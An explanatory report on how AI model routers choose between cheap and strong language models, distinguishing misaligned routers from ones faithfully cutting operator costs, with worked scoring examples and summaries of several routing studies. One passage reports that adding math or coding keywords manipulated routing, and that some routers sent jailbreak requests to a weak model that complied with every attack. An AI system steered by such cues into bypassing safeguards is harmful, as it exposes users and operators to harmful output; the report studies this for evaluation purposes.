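# Telling a misaligned AI model router from one built to cut its operator's costs

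## What a model router does and whose instructions it follows

A model router is a program that chooses which of several AI models answers a request. Chat assistants, coding tools and marketplaces that sell model access to developers use routers because models differ widely in ability, speed and running cost, and most requests do not need the best one. The operator is the company that sets the router's objective and runs the service. The user is the person or business that sends the request and relies on the answer.

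*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) describes a subscriber to a chat service who wants help proving a theorem. The subscriber enters the theorem and a plan for proving it, and the operator (Mahmood's "provider") sends the prompt either to a quick standard model or to a slower reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Suppose the standard model returns a proof with a gap in the third line. The subscriber asks it to justify that line, and its second attempt has the same gap.

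Several things could have gone wrong. The router may have learned from its training data to treat short prompts as easy, which nobody at the company wanted. The company may have decided that a flat monthly fee does not cover the reasoning model for questions like this. A software fault could have sent the prompt to the wrong model after the router chose the right one. Or the subscriber may have used up a weekly allowance for the reasoning model and dismissed the notice about it.

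### Routers, cascades and fallbacks

A router in the strict sense takes the prompt, sometimes with the conversation so far, and picks one model before any model has answered. A cascade tries a cheaper model first and passes the task on if the answer seems to fail. Sending a request to the stronger, more expensive model by either method is called escalation. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, survey dozens of both kinds and note that working services usually mix them. One cascade they describe, FrugalGPT, works down a fixed list of models. After each answer, a small network produces a reliability score from the question and answer. If the score clears a threshold, the user gets that answer; if not, the question goes to the next model on the list. A cascade's check need not establish whether the answer is correct. In Mahmood's model,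 a follow-up prompt from the user counts as a sign of failure, so the subscriber's complaint about the third line could itself trigger escalation.

A fallback is a cruder, fixed rule that switches to another model when the user reaches a usage limit, a model goes down or a safety filter fires. It does not estimate how hard the question is. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, current in December 2026, ChatGPT switches subscribers on the $200 Pro plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its medium setting once they reach the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro. OpenAI may also still switch models for safety on plans where the Instant setting no longer moves complex requests to a higher thinking level. Microsoft's router for developers redirects a request to the next most suitable model when the first choice is unavailable.

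The most obvious reason to use a router is to save money. OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market*, an August 2026 announcement from a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, reports benchmark runs at its router's cheapest and most expensive settings. On a set of coding questions, the cheap setting scored 30.4% and cost $297, while the expensive one scored 60.7% and cost $1,325. On a research benchmark, the two settings scored 62.9% and 63.0%, and the run at the expensive setting actually cost slightly less. A router's main purpose is to identify, before the money is spent, which tasks the best models would improve.

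Routers may also be built to reduce delay, since reasoning models are slow to respond, or to manage scarce capacity, a motive outsiders can easily overlook. GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* describes a coding assistant that combines two systems, one tracking which models are healthy and available, the other rating the complexity of the task. In some code editors, only the availability system is in general use, so a hard question may go to a modest model simply because the better ones are busy. Microsoft disclosed from the start, in *Introducing Copilot auto model selection (preview)* (2025), that the feature chose models by current capacity and performance. It advertised faster responses, fewer refusals for heavy use and a discount.

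### The scoring rule

Most routers that trade quality against cost apply some version of a single rule. For each available model *i* and request *x*, the router computes

q̂ᵢ(x) − λĉᵢ(x)

and chooses the model with the highest result. Here q̂ is the predicted quality of that model's answer, ĉ is the predicted cost of producing it (in money or in time), and λ, the cost weight, fixes how much answer quality the router gives up to save one unit of cost. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, prove that the rule is optimal in a definite sense. Given a budget for the average cost of a request, some value of λ, together with a rule for breaking ties, yields the highest predicted quality that the budget allows. A tighter budget means a larger λ.

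Under this rule, a router choosing between two models sends a request to the more expensive one only if its predicted advantage in quality exceeds λ times its extra cost.

Dekoninck and colleagues give an example in which two models have predicted costs of 0.9 and 1. On coding requests, the cheaper model has a predicted quality of 0.5 and the more expensive one 0.8. With λ at 1, their scores (quality minus λ times cost) are −0.4 and −0.2, so the router picks the more expensive model, and it continues to do so until λ passes 3. At λ = 4 the scores are −3.1 and −3.2, and the request goes to the cheaper, weaker model. The cheaper model can also win with λ at 1 if the router underestimates the more expensive model's quality on code. If it predicts 0.55 when the true value is 0.8, that model's score falls to −0.45. In the first case someone raised λ to give cost more weight, whereas the second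 results from a prediction error that nobody chose.

The same example has a third category, general requests, on which the two models tie. For these, the router picks at random, choosing the cheaper model 70% of the time so that average spending matches the budget. Two identical requests can therefore go to different models without any error or change of policy.

Other designs limit the quality loss and let the price vary. In *IPR* (2025), the user sets a tolerance, and the router picks the cheapest model whose predicted quality is within that tolerance of the best available. Microsoft offers its customers similar settings. Balanced mode picks the most cost-effective model within roughly 1–2% of the best predicted quality, Cost mode widens this band to about 5–6%, and Quality mode ignores cost. A band limits the predicted loss on each request, whereas the weighted rule allows a large loss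 if the saving is large enough. But neither *IPR* nor Microsoft's router limits the actual loss, which can be far more than 6% if the predictions are wrong.

### Who sets each term

A typical router learns its predictions, q̂, from records of how various models did on past questions. The operator shapes q̂ by choosing those records, without setting any particular estimate by hand. The label on each record is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the operator wants, such as accuracy on a benchmark. OpenRouter's August design used a more unusual proxy. A light classifier assigned each prompt to one of about thirty task types, and the router ranked models by how much other customers had spent on them for that type of task over the previous seven days. By December, OpenRouter was describing a different design, in which a fast decision model rates the request and a separate policy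 weighs that rating against live prices, cache status and benchmark results. Customer spending and benchmark scores can both mislead, because they are only loosely tied to whether a particular answer will help the person asking.

Dekoninck and colleagues find that cost is fairly easy to predict and that a router's success depends on how well it predicts quality. Predicting quality is hard partly because of the training data. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis point out in *Causal LLM Routing* that a service's logs record only how the chosen model did on each request, not how the others would have done. Past routing decisions therefore skew the data used to train the next router. Tsiourvas and colleagues also warn that errors compound when a router predicts quality and cost separately and then combines the predictions.

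The cost weight, λ, is a policy choice. Tsiourvas and colleagues define it as the user's sensitivity to cost and imagine basic, standard and premium tiers. That definition fits users who pay for each request, but it fits subscribers poorly. Mahmood observes that subscribers pay a fixed fee, so the operator pays for an extra request and the subscriber only has to wait. In a consumer chat service, therefore, the operator sets λ, and λ limits the operator's spending.

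Developer products often let the customer choose the setting, as Microsoft does with its three modes and OpenRouter with its five cost tiers. OpenRouter defaults to the lowest tier, so a developer who never changes the setting gets OpenRouter's choice. The customer who sets the tier may not be the person sending the request. According to OpenAI, administrators of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace could redirect reasoning requests from the automatic router to a smaller model, Thinking mini. An employee who then left the selector on Auto got the trade-off the employer had chosen. Likewise, a firm that builds a help desk on a low-cost tier is the operator for everyone who writes to it, whatever the firm's relationship to the company that built the router.

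### Four causes of a bad choice

In this report, a pattern of wrong choices is enough to call a router "misaligned". AI safety researchers often use the word for systems that might scheme, meaning conceal their aims from the people overseeing them, but a router is usually a small classifier or scoring model with no aims to conceal. *R2-Router* (2026), for instance, turns the request into a list of numbers and feeds it to a set of three-layer networks, each of which outputs a predicted quality between 0 and 1. Microsoft describes its router as a lightweight model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples and not itself a large language model, although another of its pages calls the router a "trained language model". Moslem and Kelleher describe two exceptions: Router-R1, a language model of about three billion parameters that alternates between written reasoning and calls to other models,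 and xRouter, which can answer a question itself or call on another model. Even these can be found misaligned without evidence of scheming.

A *misaligned router* is one whose choices systematically depart from what its operator intended. The software runs correctly, but its scores favor the wrong models. For example, in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), all three trained routers collapsed into predicting the most common label in their training data. Such departures don't necessarily save money. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) documents routers that call the strongest model even when a cheaper one would do as well.

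A *faithful cost-cutting router* carries out its operator's intention to put cost or capacity ahead of the user's interest. If the company in the theorem example chose a high λ knowing that some hard proofs would go to the standard model, the router is working as intended even though the subscriber got a bad proof.

A *plain malfunction* is a breakdown in carrying out the choice, such as a faulty update or a table that matches a model's name to the wrong server. As with a misaligned router, the result departs from the operator's intention, but the router needs repair, and retraining will not help. Malfunctions can be hard to recognise. A ChatGPT user's log from August 2026, posted in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026), shows a request for GPT-5.6 Thinking and an answer from GPT-5.5-mini, with no notice of a usage limit. We cannot tell from the log alone whether this was a bug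 or an unannounced restriction.

The last cause is *a limit the user was told about*. The Pro subscriber who has used up the week's GPT-6 Pro messages gets a weaker model under a published rule that names the replacement. Disclosure is less complete for ordinary Thinking limits, where the same OpenAI help page says only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model" and doesn't specify which one.

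### The two-step test

Once malfunction and disclosed limits have been ruled out, two comparisons distinguish a misaligned router from a faithful cost-cutting one. The first is between the router's choice and what the operator intended. A misaligned router's choice departs from that intention. The second is between the operator's intention and the user's interest. A faithful cost-cutting router does what the operator intended, but that intention conflicts with the user's interest.

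The first step is to compare the router's behavior with what its operator intended, rather than with its scoring rule, which is itself a proxy for that intention. If an operator wants hard proofs to reach the reasoning model but its engineers mistakenly set λ too high, the router is misaligned even though it follows the rule perfectly. The comparison requires some evidence of intention beyond the code, such as a design document, the targets staff used to tune the router, or what the company did when it learned of the result. If the operator sees that hard proofs are going to the weak model and leaves the router alone because it welcomes the savings, it has adopted that outcome from then on.

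The second comparison also needs care, because the strongest model is not always best for the user. Mahmood measures what a user gains from one attempt as Vp − t, where V is the value of a solved task, p is the model's chance of solving it and t is the value lost by waiting. Suppose a standard model has p = 0.3 and t = 0.05, and a reasoning model has p = 0.6 and t = 0.4. If the user values the proof at 1, an attempt by the standard model is worth 0.25 and one by the reasoning model 0.20, so the standard model is better. If the user values it at 3, the attempts are worth 0.85 and 1.40, so the reasoning model is better. The user knows V but the operator mostly doesn't, so the operator can serve some users badly without meaning to put cost first.

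Both comparisons can fail at once. An operator might set λ high to save money, intending to escalate only the hardest proofs. If the router has learned to treat longer prompts as harder, it will send long, easy prompts to the reasoning model and short, very hard ones to the standard model. Retraining would get the hardest proofs to the reasoning model. A subscriber whose proof is hard, but not among the hardest, would still get the standard model, because that is what the operator intended.

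## How a router comes to pursue something its operator did not intend

A router that computes q̂ᵢ(x) − λĉᵢ(x) can depart from its operator's intention in two ways, even when the software runs as written and no one has mis-set λ. First, its predictions may be wrong because it has not learned which questions need a stronger model and relies instead on a cruder pattern in its training data. Second, its predictions may be sound, but the score it maximizes is only a proxy for what the operator wanted. A company that wanted its hardest questions to go to its best model can end up with a router that does well on every benchmark but sends those questions to the cheap model.

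Better training data may fix a router's bad predictions but cannot fix a bad rule, which the router will follow more exactly as its predictions improve.

### Copying the most common label

For *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Saloni Garg and Amit Sagtani ran four of Google's Gemma 4 models, with about 2 billion to 31 billion parameters, on more than 51,000 questions. A copy of one of the four models judged each answer, scoring it 0, 1 or 2. The correct label for a question was the smallest model whose answer scored 2. Garg and Sagtani then trained three routers on 12,000 general instructions to predict that label. Two routers used only simple features such as length and punctuation, and the third was a small language model that read the text. The smallest model was the correct label for 79.3% of the instructions and the largest for 4.2%.

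On 3,000 new instructions, the routers were right 79.27%, 79.30% and 79.40% of the time. A program that ignored the instruction and always named the smallest model would have been right 79.3% of the time. The two simpler routers identified none of the instructions that needed a larger model. The third identified 3.6% of those that needed the second-largest model and none of those that needed any other larger model.

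Two controls show where this behavior came from. In one, Garg and Sagtani replaced the features with random numbers. In the other, they shuffled the labels among the instructions. Accuracy was 79.30% both times, so the routers' choices reflected how often each label occurred and owed almost nothing to what the instructions said.

Garg and Sagtani also report that the router made 621 errors by choosing too small a model and one by choosing too large a model. This imbalance follows from the collapse, so it isn't independent evidence of a strong bias toward cheaper models. Of the 3,000 instructions, 20.7% (621) needed a larger model, and a router that sends everything to the smallest model gets exactly those wrong.

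The training procedure for these routers penalized every wrong label equally. Under that penalty, when an instruction gives no useful clue, the best guess is the most common label. Nobody had told the routers to save money. The damage grows as the questions get harder. On medical exam questions, the smallest model picked the right option 42.9% of the time and the largest 83.3%, so a router that always picks the smallest model loses about 40 percentage points of accuracy. One question asked which supplement to recommend for a five-day-old breastfed boy. The smallest model answered "rickets", the disease that the supplement prevents, while the two largest models answered correctly.

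A much milder imbalance can have a similar effect. *Arbitrage* (2025) describes a system in which a small model drafts a chain of reasoning and a router decides at each step whether to escalate. Steps where the draft was good enough outnumbered the others by only two to one, but the router trained on the raw data assigned very low probabilities to escalation and escalated too rarely. Discarding surplus examples until the two groups were equal made its predictions better balanced.

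Garg and Sagtani tried a related repair, giving the rare labels more weight in training, and the collapse disappeared. The new router identified 54.8% of the instructions that needed the largest model, and 13.3% and 9.3% of those that needed the two models in between. But it now identified only 47.1% of the instructions that the smallest model could handle, and its overall accuracy fell to 41.6%. Garg and Sagtani conclude that a router can learn the task if its training objective accounts for the imbalance. The evidence for that is thin, because the repaired router identified an average of about 31% of the instructions under each label, and random guessing among four models would identify 25%.

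The repair mostly replaced one kind of error with another. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) reports the same pattern among routers that choose between cheap and expensive ways for models to collaborate on a problem. Some of the routers that solved the most problems cut under-escalation to 6–11%, but they over-escalated in 63–71% of cases.

The labels may also be wrong. On a set of general-knowledge questions with an answer key, Garg and Sagtani's judge gave full marks to 58.3% of the largest model's answers, although the model picked the right option 82.1% of the time. A router trained on such marks would learn that the largest model rarely helps, when it often does. The instructions used to train the three collapsed routers had no answer key, so we cannot tell how much the same error affected those routers.

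### A standing preference for the expensive model

A router can also fail in the opposite direction and waste its operator's money. *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Guannan Lai, Long Chen and Han-Jia Ye's revision of their paper *When Routing Collapses*, examines routers that rule out any model that would cost more than the budget for a request, then pick the highest-scoring model that remains. On RouterBench, a benchmark with 11 models, several of these routers sent nearly every question to GPT-4 once the budget allowed it. An oracle, a hypothetical router that is given every model's result in advance and picks the cheapest of the best, used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of the questions.

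Opportunities to overpay were common. For 94.7% of the RouterBench questions, at least two models at different prices did equally well. But ties alone do not explain the pattern, since a router with no preference between two equally good models would pick the expensive one only half the time. To find the source of the preference, Lai and colleagues split each router's score for model *i* on question *x* into two parts:

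Sᵢ(x) = S̄ᵢ + rᵢ(x)

S̄ᵢ is the model's average score over all questions, and rᵢ(x) is the remainder specific to this question, which averages zero. Each part was then used alone to choose a model. The table shows how often each type of router gave the more expensive of two equally good models the higher score, with 50% meaning no preference.

| Type of router | Full score | Model average alone | Question-specific remainder alone |
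|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (predicts each model's quality) | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0% |
| Nearest neighbors (looks up results on similar past questions) | 78.8% | 94.8% | 47.7% |
| Ranking (learns which of two models does better) | 81.6% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Classification (predicts the winning model) | 53.0% | 56.6% | 48.4% |

In the first three types, the preference comes entirely from the model average and not from the part of the score that depends on the question.

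An experiment with artificial scores supports this reading. When Lai and colleagues added random noise to the scores, the preference stayed at about 50%. When they also gave a small bonus to models that had done well in the training data, the preference rose to between 68% and 79% on the four benchmarks. Assigning the same bonuses at random brought it back to about 50%.

A model's average performance influences each type of router differently. A regression router with little information shifts its estimate for each question toward the model's overall record. A nearest-neighbor router does something similar when it averages over many past questions, and its preference for the strongest model grew as Lai and colleagues increased the number of questions it averaged. A ranking router learns nothing from ties, so it favors the generally stronger model even on questions where a weaker one would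 do as well. Classification routers depend on how engineers choose a winner when several models tie, which may explain why their preference is so weak. The routers also overused the strongest model on the questions they had trained on, so poor generalization to new questions is not the main cause.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar diagnosis in *The Routing Plateau* after testing 21 routers on five benchmarks. On hard questions, which only a few of the available models answered correctly, the successful models were a fairly mixed group. The routers still chose models in nearly the same proportions as they did across all questions, strongly favoring the model with the best overall record. Even the best routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below an oracle.

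The collapse onto the smallest model and the drift toward GPT-4 are therefore closely related. In both, the router has learned about the models in general and little about the particular question. Garg and Sagtani's labels marked the cheapest adequate model, so a router trained on them learned that the small model is usually good enough. Lai and colleagues' routers learned from quality alone that GPT-4 is usually best.

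A flawed objective also contributes to the overspending. Most of the scores in Lai and colleagues' tests contain no term for cost, so nothing steers the router to the cheaper of two adequate models within the budget. They also tested Jev 1.14, a commercial decision model with no training in routing, and instructed it to consider only expected quality and ignore cost. Jev followed these instructions, and with no budget limit, 97.7% of its adequate choices on RouterBench cost more than necessary.

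To fix this, Lai and colleagues built a router called EquiRouter. It keeps the model averages, because removing them made the router choose inadequate models more often, but it learns by comparing pairs of models. For each question, it learns to rank the better-performing model higher, or the cheaper one if both did equally well. In their tests, EquiRouter matched the best single model at between 78% and 95% of that model's cost, depending on the benchmark. Many of the other routers never matched it, and those that did cost more.

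The diagnosis accounts for less of the improvement than one might expect. Without the rule that favors the cheaper of two equal models, EquiRouter's costs rose by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points of the best model's cost. When Lai and colleagues used a larger share of the data for training, some other routers overtook it on three of the four benchmarks. Lu and colleagues, who cite the earlier version of the paper, measured EquiRouter's average accuracy at 76.79%, compared with 76.95% for a plain nearest-neighbor router. The two routers also scored almost the same on a measure that includes cost.

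### Routing by subject

A question's subject is easy to recognize, and it is more specific than a model's overall record but less specific than the question's details. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested three open-source routers trained on comparisons of chatbot answers, some judged by people and some by GPT-4. The strong model was GPT-4o, and the weak ones were small open models from 2023 and 2024. Most of the test tasks were simple, chosen because the weak model could do them as well as the strong one. The routers still sent between 92% and 100% of the simple coding, arithmetic and translation requests to GPT-4o.

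In a further test, Kassem and colleagues added mathematical or coding keywords to prompts about writing, science and role-play that had gone to the weak model. On average, this switched 98% of them to the strong model, which showed how superficial the cue was. Adjusting the routers' threshold for escalation did not fix the problem, because it moved whole subjects at once. As the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the share of math questions going to GPT-4o fell from 100% to zero, and prompts in other categories, such as role-play, also shifted to the weak model.

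Two commercial routers from Amazon, choosing between other pairs of models, did better on simple code, sending about 30% of it to the stronger model. They still sent roughly two thirds of the simple arithmetic to the stronger model.

The most serious result was that two of the open-source routers sent at least 92% of harmful requests to the weak model, Mistral 7B, which complied with every attack in the test. GPT-4o refused all the harmful requests that didn't use a jailbreaking technique. An operator that adopted one of these routers to save money would also have weakened its safeguards, presumably without meaning to.

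Kassem and colleagues suspect that most code and math examples in the training data favored the strong model. They did not confirm this because it would have meant sorting about 100,000 examples by subject. They suggest adding simple examples from the affected subjects to fix the problem, but they did not test any fix.

Routing by subject can be reasonable. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models on 294 questions and counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right in two separate runs. By that standard, routing could improve the result on only 29 questions. If most of the apparent gain from routing comes from luck or task type, a router that looks only at the subject may be missing little. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) bases a repair on this idea. It treats a model's result on a single question as too noisy to learn from and trains the router on success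 rates across clusters of similar questions. The paper reports better accuracy than competing routers on math, coding and reasoning benchmarks.

However, Lu and colleagues repeated each answer ten times on one of their benchmarks and found that about 93% of the gap between the best router and the oracle remained. How much a router could learn from individual questions thus seems to depend heavily on the models and the benchmark. Kassem and colleagues' simple tasks are the clearest case against routing by subject, because the cheap model would have done just as well on them.

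### The random router at matched cost

The studies so far concern routers that learned too little. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual objective would reward some of the same behavior even in a router that had learned a lot. The researchers work at Fastino Labs, an AI company, and built their own router for the study. In August 2026 they sent 800 benchmark questions to six commercial routers in 14 settings. The routers came from OpenRouter, Microsoft, Not Diamond, vLLM, Nadir and Orca. The researchers recorded which model each router chose, then ran that model themselves so that they could apply the same prices and grading throughout.

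Each router was compared with a random router that ignores the question and picks between two models by chance, in proportions that give the same average cost as the router being tested. The random router's accuracy and cost are weighted averages of the two models' figures, so changing the proportions moves it along a straight line between them on a chart of accuracy against cost. A router that gains anything useful from reading the question, and has equally good models to choose from, should land above that line.

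None of the 14 router settings answered more questions correctly than a random router at the same cost. The random router chose between Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheap model, and Claude Opus 5 with a high reasoning setting, the most accurate model in the study. OpenRouter's automatic router at its medium setting cost $42.95 per thousand questions and got 76.1% of them right, 5.5 percentage points fewer than the random router at the same cost. Across the settings, the shortfall ranged from 1.0 point for vLLM's router, which is within the margin of error, to 10.5 points for Orca's. Wang and colleagues had given vLLM's router their own training data.

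A router can fall short because of the models available to it, even if it judges questions well. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. A router that spreads its requests over older or less cost-effective models will lose to that pair however well it judges the questions. When Wang and colleagues allowed for this by using models that each router had access to, five of the 14 settings were within the margin of error of the random router, and the other nine were still worse. They conclude that a poor selection of models is the more likely cause when a router does worse than random. Some of the routers were also built for other purposes. OpenRouter's ranked models by popularity, and vLLM's had no mechanism for saving money.

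A router's measured benefit depends heavily on the baseline. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested ten routing methods on 21 datasets and found that several recent methods, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists that benchmark's average scores as 48.79 for picking at random from all the models, 68.01 for the best single model, and about 72 for the best routers. A router can easily beat a random choice among dozens of models, and most of that gain comes from avoiding the bad ones.

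### Why the hardest questions go to the cheap model

Wang and colleagues call the first pattern they found *difficulty blindness*: the router's choices have little to do with how hard the questions are. They explain it with a model from educational testing that places ability and difficulty on a single scale. If the strong model has ability θ₁, the weak model has ability θ₂, and the question has difficulty d, escalation raises the chance of a correct answer by

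σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time.

Suppose the strong model's ability, θ₁, is 2 and the weak model's, θ₂, is 0. On an easy question, with difficulty d = −3, the strong model succeeds 99.3% of the time and the weak one 95.3%, so escalation gains about 4 percentage points. On a question halfway between their abilities, with d = 1, they succeed 73.1% and 26.9% of the time, a gain of about 46 points. On a very hard question, with d = 5, they succeed 4.7% and 0.7% of the time, a gain of about 4 points.

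Suppose λ times the extra cost of the strong model is 0.1, or 10 points. The router sends the middle question to the strong model and leaves the very easy and very hard ones to the weak model. Its predictions are accurate, but every correct answer adds the same amount to its score, and the same spending produces more correct answers on moderately difficult questions.

The same thing happened in Wang and colleagues' data. They let a cheap model answer four fifths of the questions and an expensive model the remaining fifth. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher (margin of error 3.0 points) when the expensive model answered the second-hardest fifth than when it answered the hardest fifth. The commercial routers' choices depended little on difficulty. No setting scored above +0.20 on Wang and colleagues' scale, where +1 means that the harder of two questions always goes to the more capable model and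 0 means no relationship.

Whether this counts as misalignment depends on what the operator intended. If the operator wanted as many correct answers as possible for its money, the router worked as intended, and any complaint is about the operator's incentives. If the operator wanted difficult work to go to its best model, as sales pitches for routing usually suggest, the router met the stated objective without doing what the operator wanted.

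### Short answers and familiar sources

Providers charge by the amount of text a model produces, so a long answer from an expensive model costs much more than a short one. Suppose the strong model would raise the chance of success by 0.3 on each of two questions, at an extra cost of 1 unit for the first and 10 for the second. With λ at 0.05, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.5. The gain exceeds only the first penalty, so the router sends only the first question to the strong model, although the user would benefit equally from a stronger answer to either question.

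Questions with longer answers tended to be harder, so a router that responded to difficulty would escalate them more often. The router did the opposite, which Wang and colleagues call *length reversal*. Escalating the fifth of questions with the shortest answers gave 59.5% accuracy at a cost of $1.03 per thousand questions. Escalating the hardest fifth added only 1.6 points and cost more than 60 times as much. Escalating the questions between the 60th and 80th percentiles of answer length was more accurate than escalating the hardest fifth and cost 46% as much. They describe the router's behavior as "accuracy hacking", meaning that it calls the better model when doing so is cheapest.

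Five of the 14 commercial settings showed significant length reversal. Such behavior scores well under the objective, but that does not necessarily explain how these products came to behave that way. Three of the five settings belong to OpenRouter, whose router followed popularity and did not predict quality, according to Wang and colleagues. Its customers may have preferred expensive models for tasks that happen to have short answers. Showing that an objective produced a particular product's behavior would require knowing how the developer trained and tuned that product.

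The third pattern resembles the routing by subject that Kassem and colleagues found. A benchmark usually combines questions from several sources, such as a set of school math problems and a set of trivia. A router can do well overall by recognizing the source and sending nearly all of its questions to one model. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the choice of model followed the source, on a scale from 0 for no relationship to 1 for complete dependence. Twelve of the 14 settings scored between 0.36 and 0.68. vLLM's router, which is designed to assign models by category, scored 0.79, and Orca's scored about zero. Within a single source, most settings showed no clear tendency to send harder questions to better models.

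Routing by a question's source is an attractive shortcut because source is much easier to recognize than difficulty. Its apparent benefit may also come partly from length. Routing by source beat random routing at the two lowest budgets when Wang and colleagues charged each answer at its actual cost, but the advantage disappeared when they charged each answer at its model's average cost. The shortcut is also fragile. If the math questions in the training data are mostly difficult, the router learns to send all math to the strong model, including the trivial sums that Kassem and colleagues tried.

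### A new objective and a disappointing router

Wang and colleagues propose three changes to how developers evaluate routers. They counter difficulty blindness by separating out a "hard band" of questions that at least half of their 26 models failed, which made up 26.2% of the test. A router earns credit for escalating these questions, whatever the result, and for high accuracy and low cost on the others. They counter length reversal by charging each answer at the model's average cost. To counter routing by source, they check whether the router's predictions rank questions correctly by difficulty within each source.

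They then built a router to these specifications. It estimates a question's difficulty from the internal activity of a medium-sized language model as that model reads it. The router sends questions above a difficulty threshold to Opus 5 and the rest to Gemini 3.7 Flash. It avoided the three patterns but did not beat the random router on ordinary accuracy. On question categories absent from its training data, it scored 0.2 to 0.7 points below the random router at three budgets, roughly at the edge of the margin of error. On familiar categories, it scored 0.1 to 0.4 points below.

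Better predictions would hardly have helped. Wang and colleagues tested a hypothetical router that was given the true difficulty of every question, and it finished within 0.2 points of chance. The two models were too similar for routing to matter much. Even on the hard band, Opus 5 led Gemini 3.7 Flash by 7.2 points, which is less than the 7.6-point margin of error.

The result changed when a much weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash so that the choice between models mattered more. The imaginary router now did worse than chance by 1.9, 3.8 and 6.4 points as the budget rose. It sent the hardest questions to Opus 5, as an operator might well want, but these often had the longest and most expensive answers. The random router could afford to escalate many more questions for the same money. This is the study's strongest evidence that the standard objective can penalize the behavior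 that routing is supposed to provide.

Wang and colleagues' router did a little better on the new measures. When the categories were familiar, it escalated more of the hard band than the random router did at most budgets, but with unfamiliar categories it did so only within two narrow budget ranges. This is little evidence that users would be better off, because the new measures count how many hard questions are escalated, and a router could get full marks on the hard band even if none of those questions were solved.

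### Should the strong model try questions that no model can solve?

The case for rewarding escalation this way rests partly on a claim about users. When no model can solve a question, the standard objective does not reward the router for choosing a better, more expensive one. Wang and colleagues believe that users would still prefer the more capable model to try, and would turn to it themselves if they knew a weaker one had answered. They present this as a judgment, without evidence from users, and call the correction optional for readers who disagree.

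One argument in their favor is that a finding that no model can solve a question is often unreliable. Garg and Sagtani's judge found no fully correct answer from any of the four Gemma models for 17.0% of their questions. When they gave a sample of these to an outside model, DeepSeek V3, it solved 46.7% of the general-knowledge questions and 36.2% of the medical ones. The test itself caused some of the original failures. For example, a length limit cut off 65% of the answers to the general-knowledge questions. Wang and colleagues generated only one answer per model for each question, so a second attempt might solve some of the questions that seemed impossible. A strong model's failed answer may also contain useful work, such as a correct first half of a proof, that gets no credit under right-or-wrong grading.

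But if a question is beyond every model, many users would be better off with a quick failure. When the chance of success is zero, Mahmood's formula, Vp − t, leaves only the penalty for waiting. With the penalties from the earlier example, the standard model's attempt is worth −0.05 and the reasoning model's −0.4. Under Lai and colleagues' definition of overpayment, choosing any model but the cheapest is also a waste if all the models fail equally. A capable model's mistakes may also be harder to notice. On medical questions, Garg and Sagtani's judge tended to give the two larger models full marks for confident, well-organized answers even when they had chosen the wrong option.

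In practice, neither the router nor the user can identify impossible questions beforehand, and the hard band contains both impossible questions and difficult ones. For the difficult ones, the right choice depends on how much the answer is worth. The strong model solves the very hard question 4.7% of the time and the weak one 0.7%. With the same penalties for waiting, the longer wait is worthwhile only if the user values a solution at more than about 8.6, on the scale where the theorem in the earlier example was worth 1 or 3. Someone checking homework would rather have the quick answer, while a mathematician who has spent a year on the theorem might gladly wait for a one-in-twenty chance. An objective that counts every solved question equally doesn't account for this difference.

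## How a router can serve its operator faithfully at the user's expense

A router can predict every model's performance perfectly, pursue exactly what its operator wants, and still give users worse service than they could have had. Mahmood determines when this happens by modeling routing as a game in which the operator commits to a routing policy and the user, knowing that policy, decides whether to keep prompting after a failed answer.

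The operator has two models. As before, an attempt by either is worth *Vp* − *t* to a user on a flat subscription, where *V* is the task's value, *p* is the chance of success, and *t* is the cost of waiting. Mahmood adds that each attempt costs the operator *c*, and that a user giving up costs it *P* in expected revenue, because some disappointed users cancel. *V*, *t*, *c* and *P* are all in the same unit of money.

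The operator decides which model answers first and, if that is the weak one, how often to escalate to the strong one after a failure. It wants to minimize the total of its running costs and its losses from users who give up. The user's satisfaction affects that total only by influencing whether the user stays.

Suppose V = 1 and the two models have the figures below. The last four rows assume the user keeps trying until the task is done.

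| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Delay per attempt, *t* | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Operator's cost per attempt, *c* | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Average number of attempts, 1/*p* | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| Cost-of-pass, *c*/*p* | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Total delay, *t*/*p* | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| User's gain, *V* − *t*/*p* | 0.667 | 0.778 |

### The operator's choice and the user's loss

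An attempt is worth 0.2 to the user with the weak model and 0.7 with the strong one. Both values are positive, so the user retries after each failure and eventually succeeds with either model. Because the user never gives up, *P* doesn't affect the operator's choice, and the operator compares only each model's cost-of-pass, which is its cost per attempt divided by its chance of success. The weak model needs three times as many attempts but still costs half as much per success, so the operator picks it.

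The operator also has no reason to switch to the strong model after the weak one fails. Further attempts by the weak model will cost the operator another 0.167 on average, while using the strong model will cost 0.333. The subscriber who complains about the third line of a proof therefore gets the weak model again, however many times it has failed.

The strong model would have given the user 0.778 − 0.667 = 0.111 more utility. This is the user utility gap, the difference between the utility the user would get from the best routing for them and what they get from the operator's routing. Mahmood calls it a "misalignment gap", but this router is not misaligned in the sense used so far, because it does what its operator intended.

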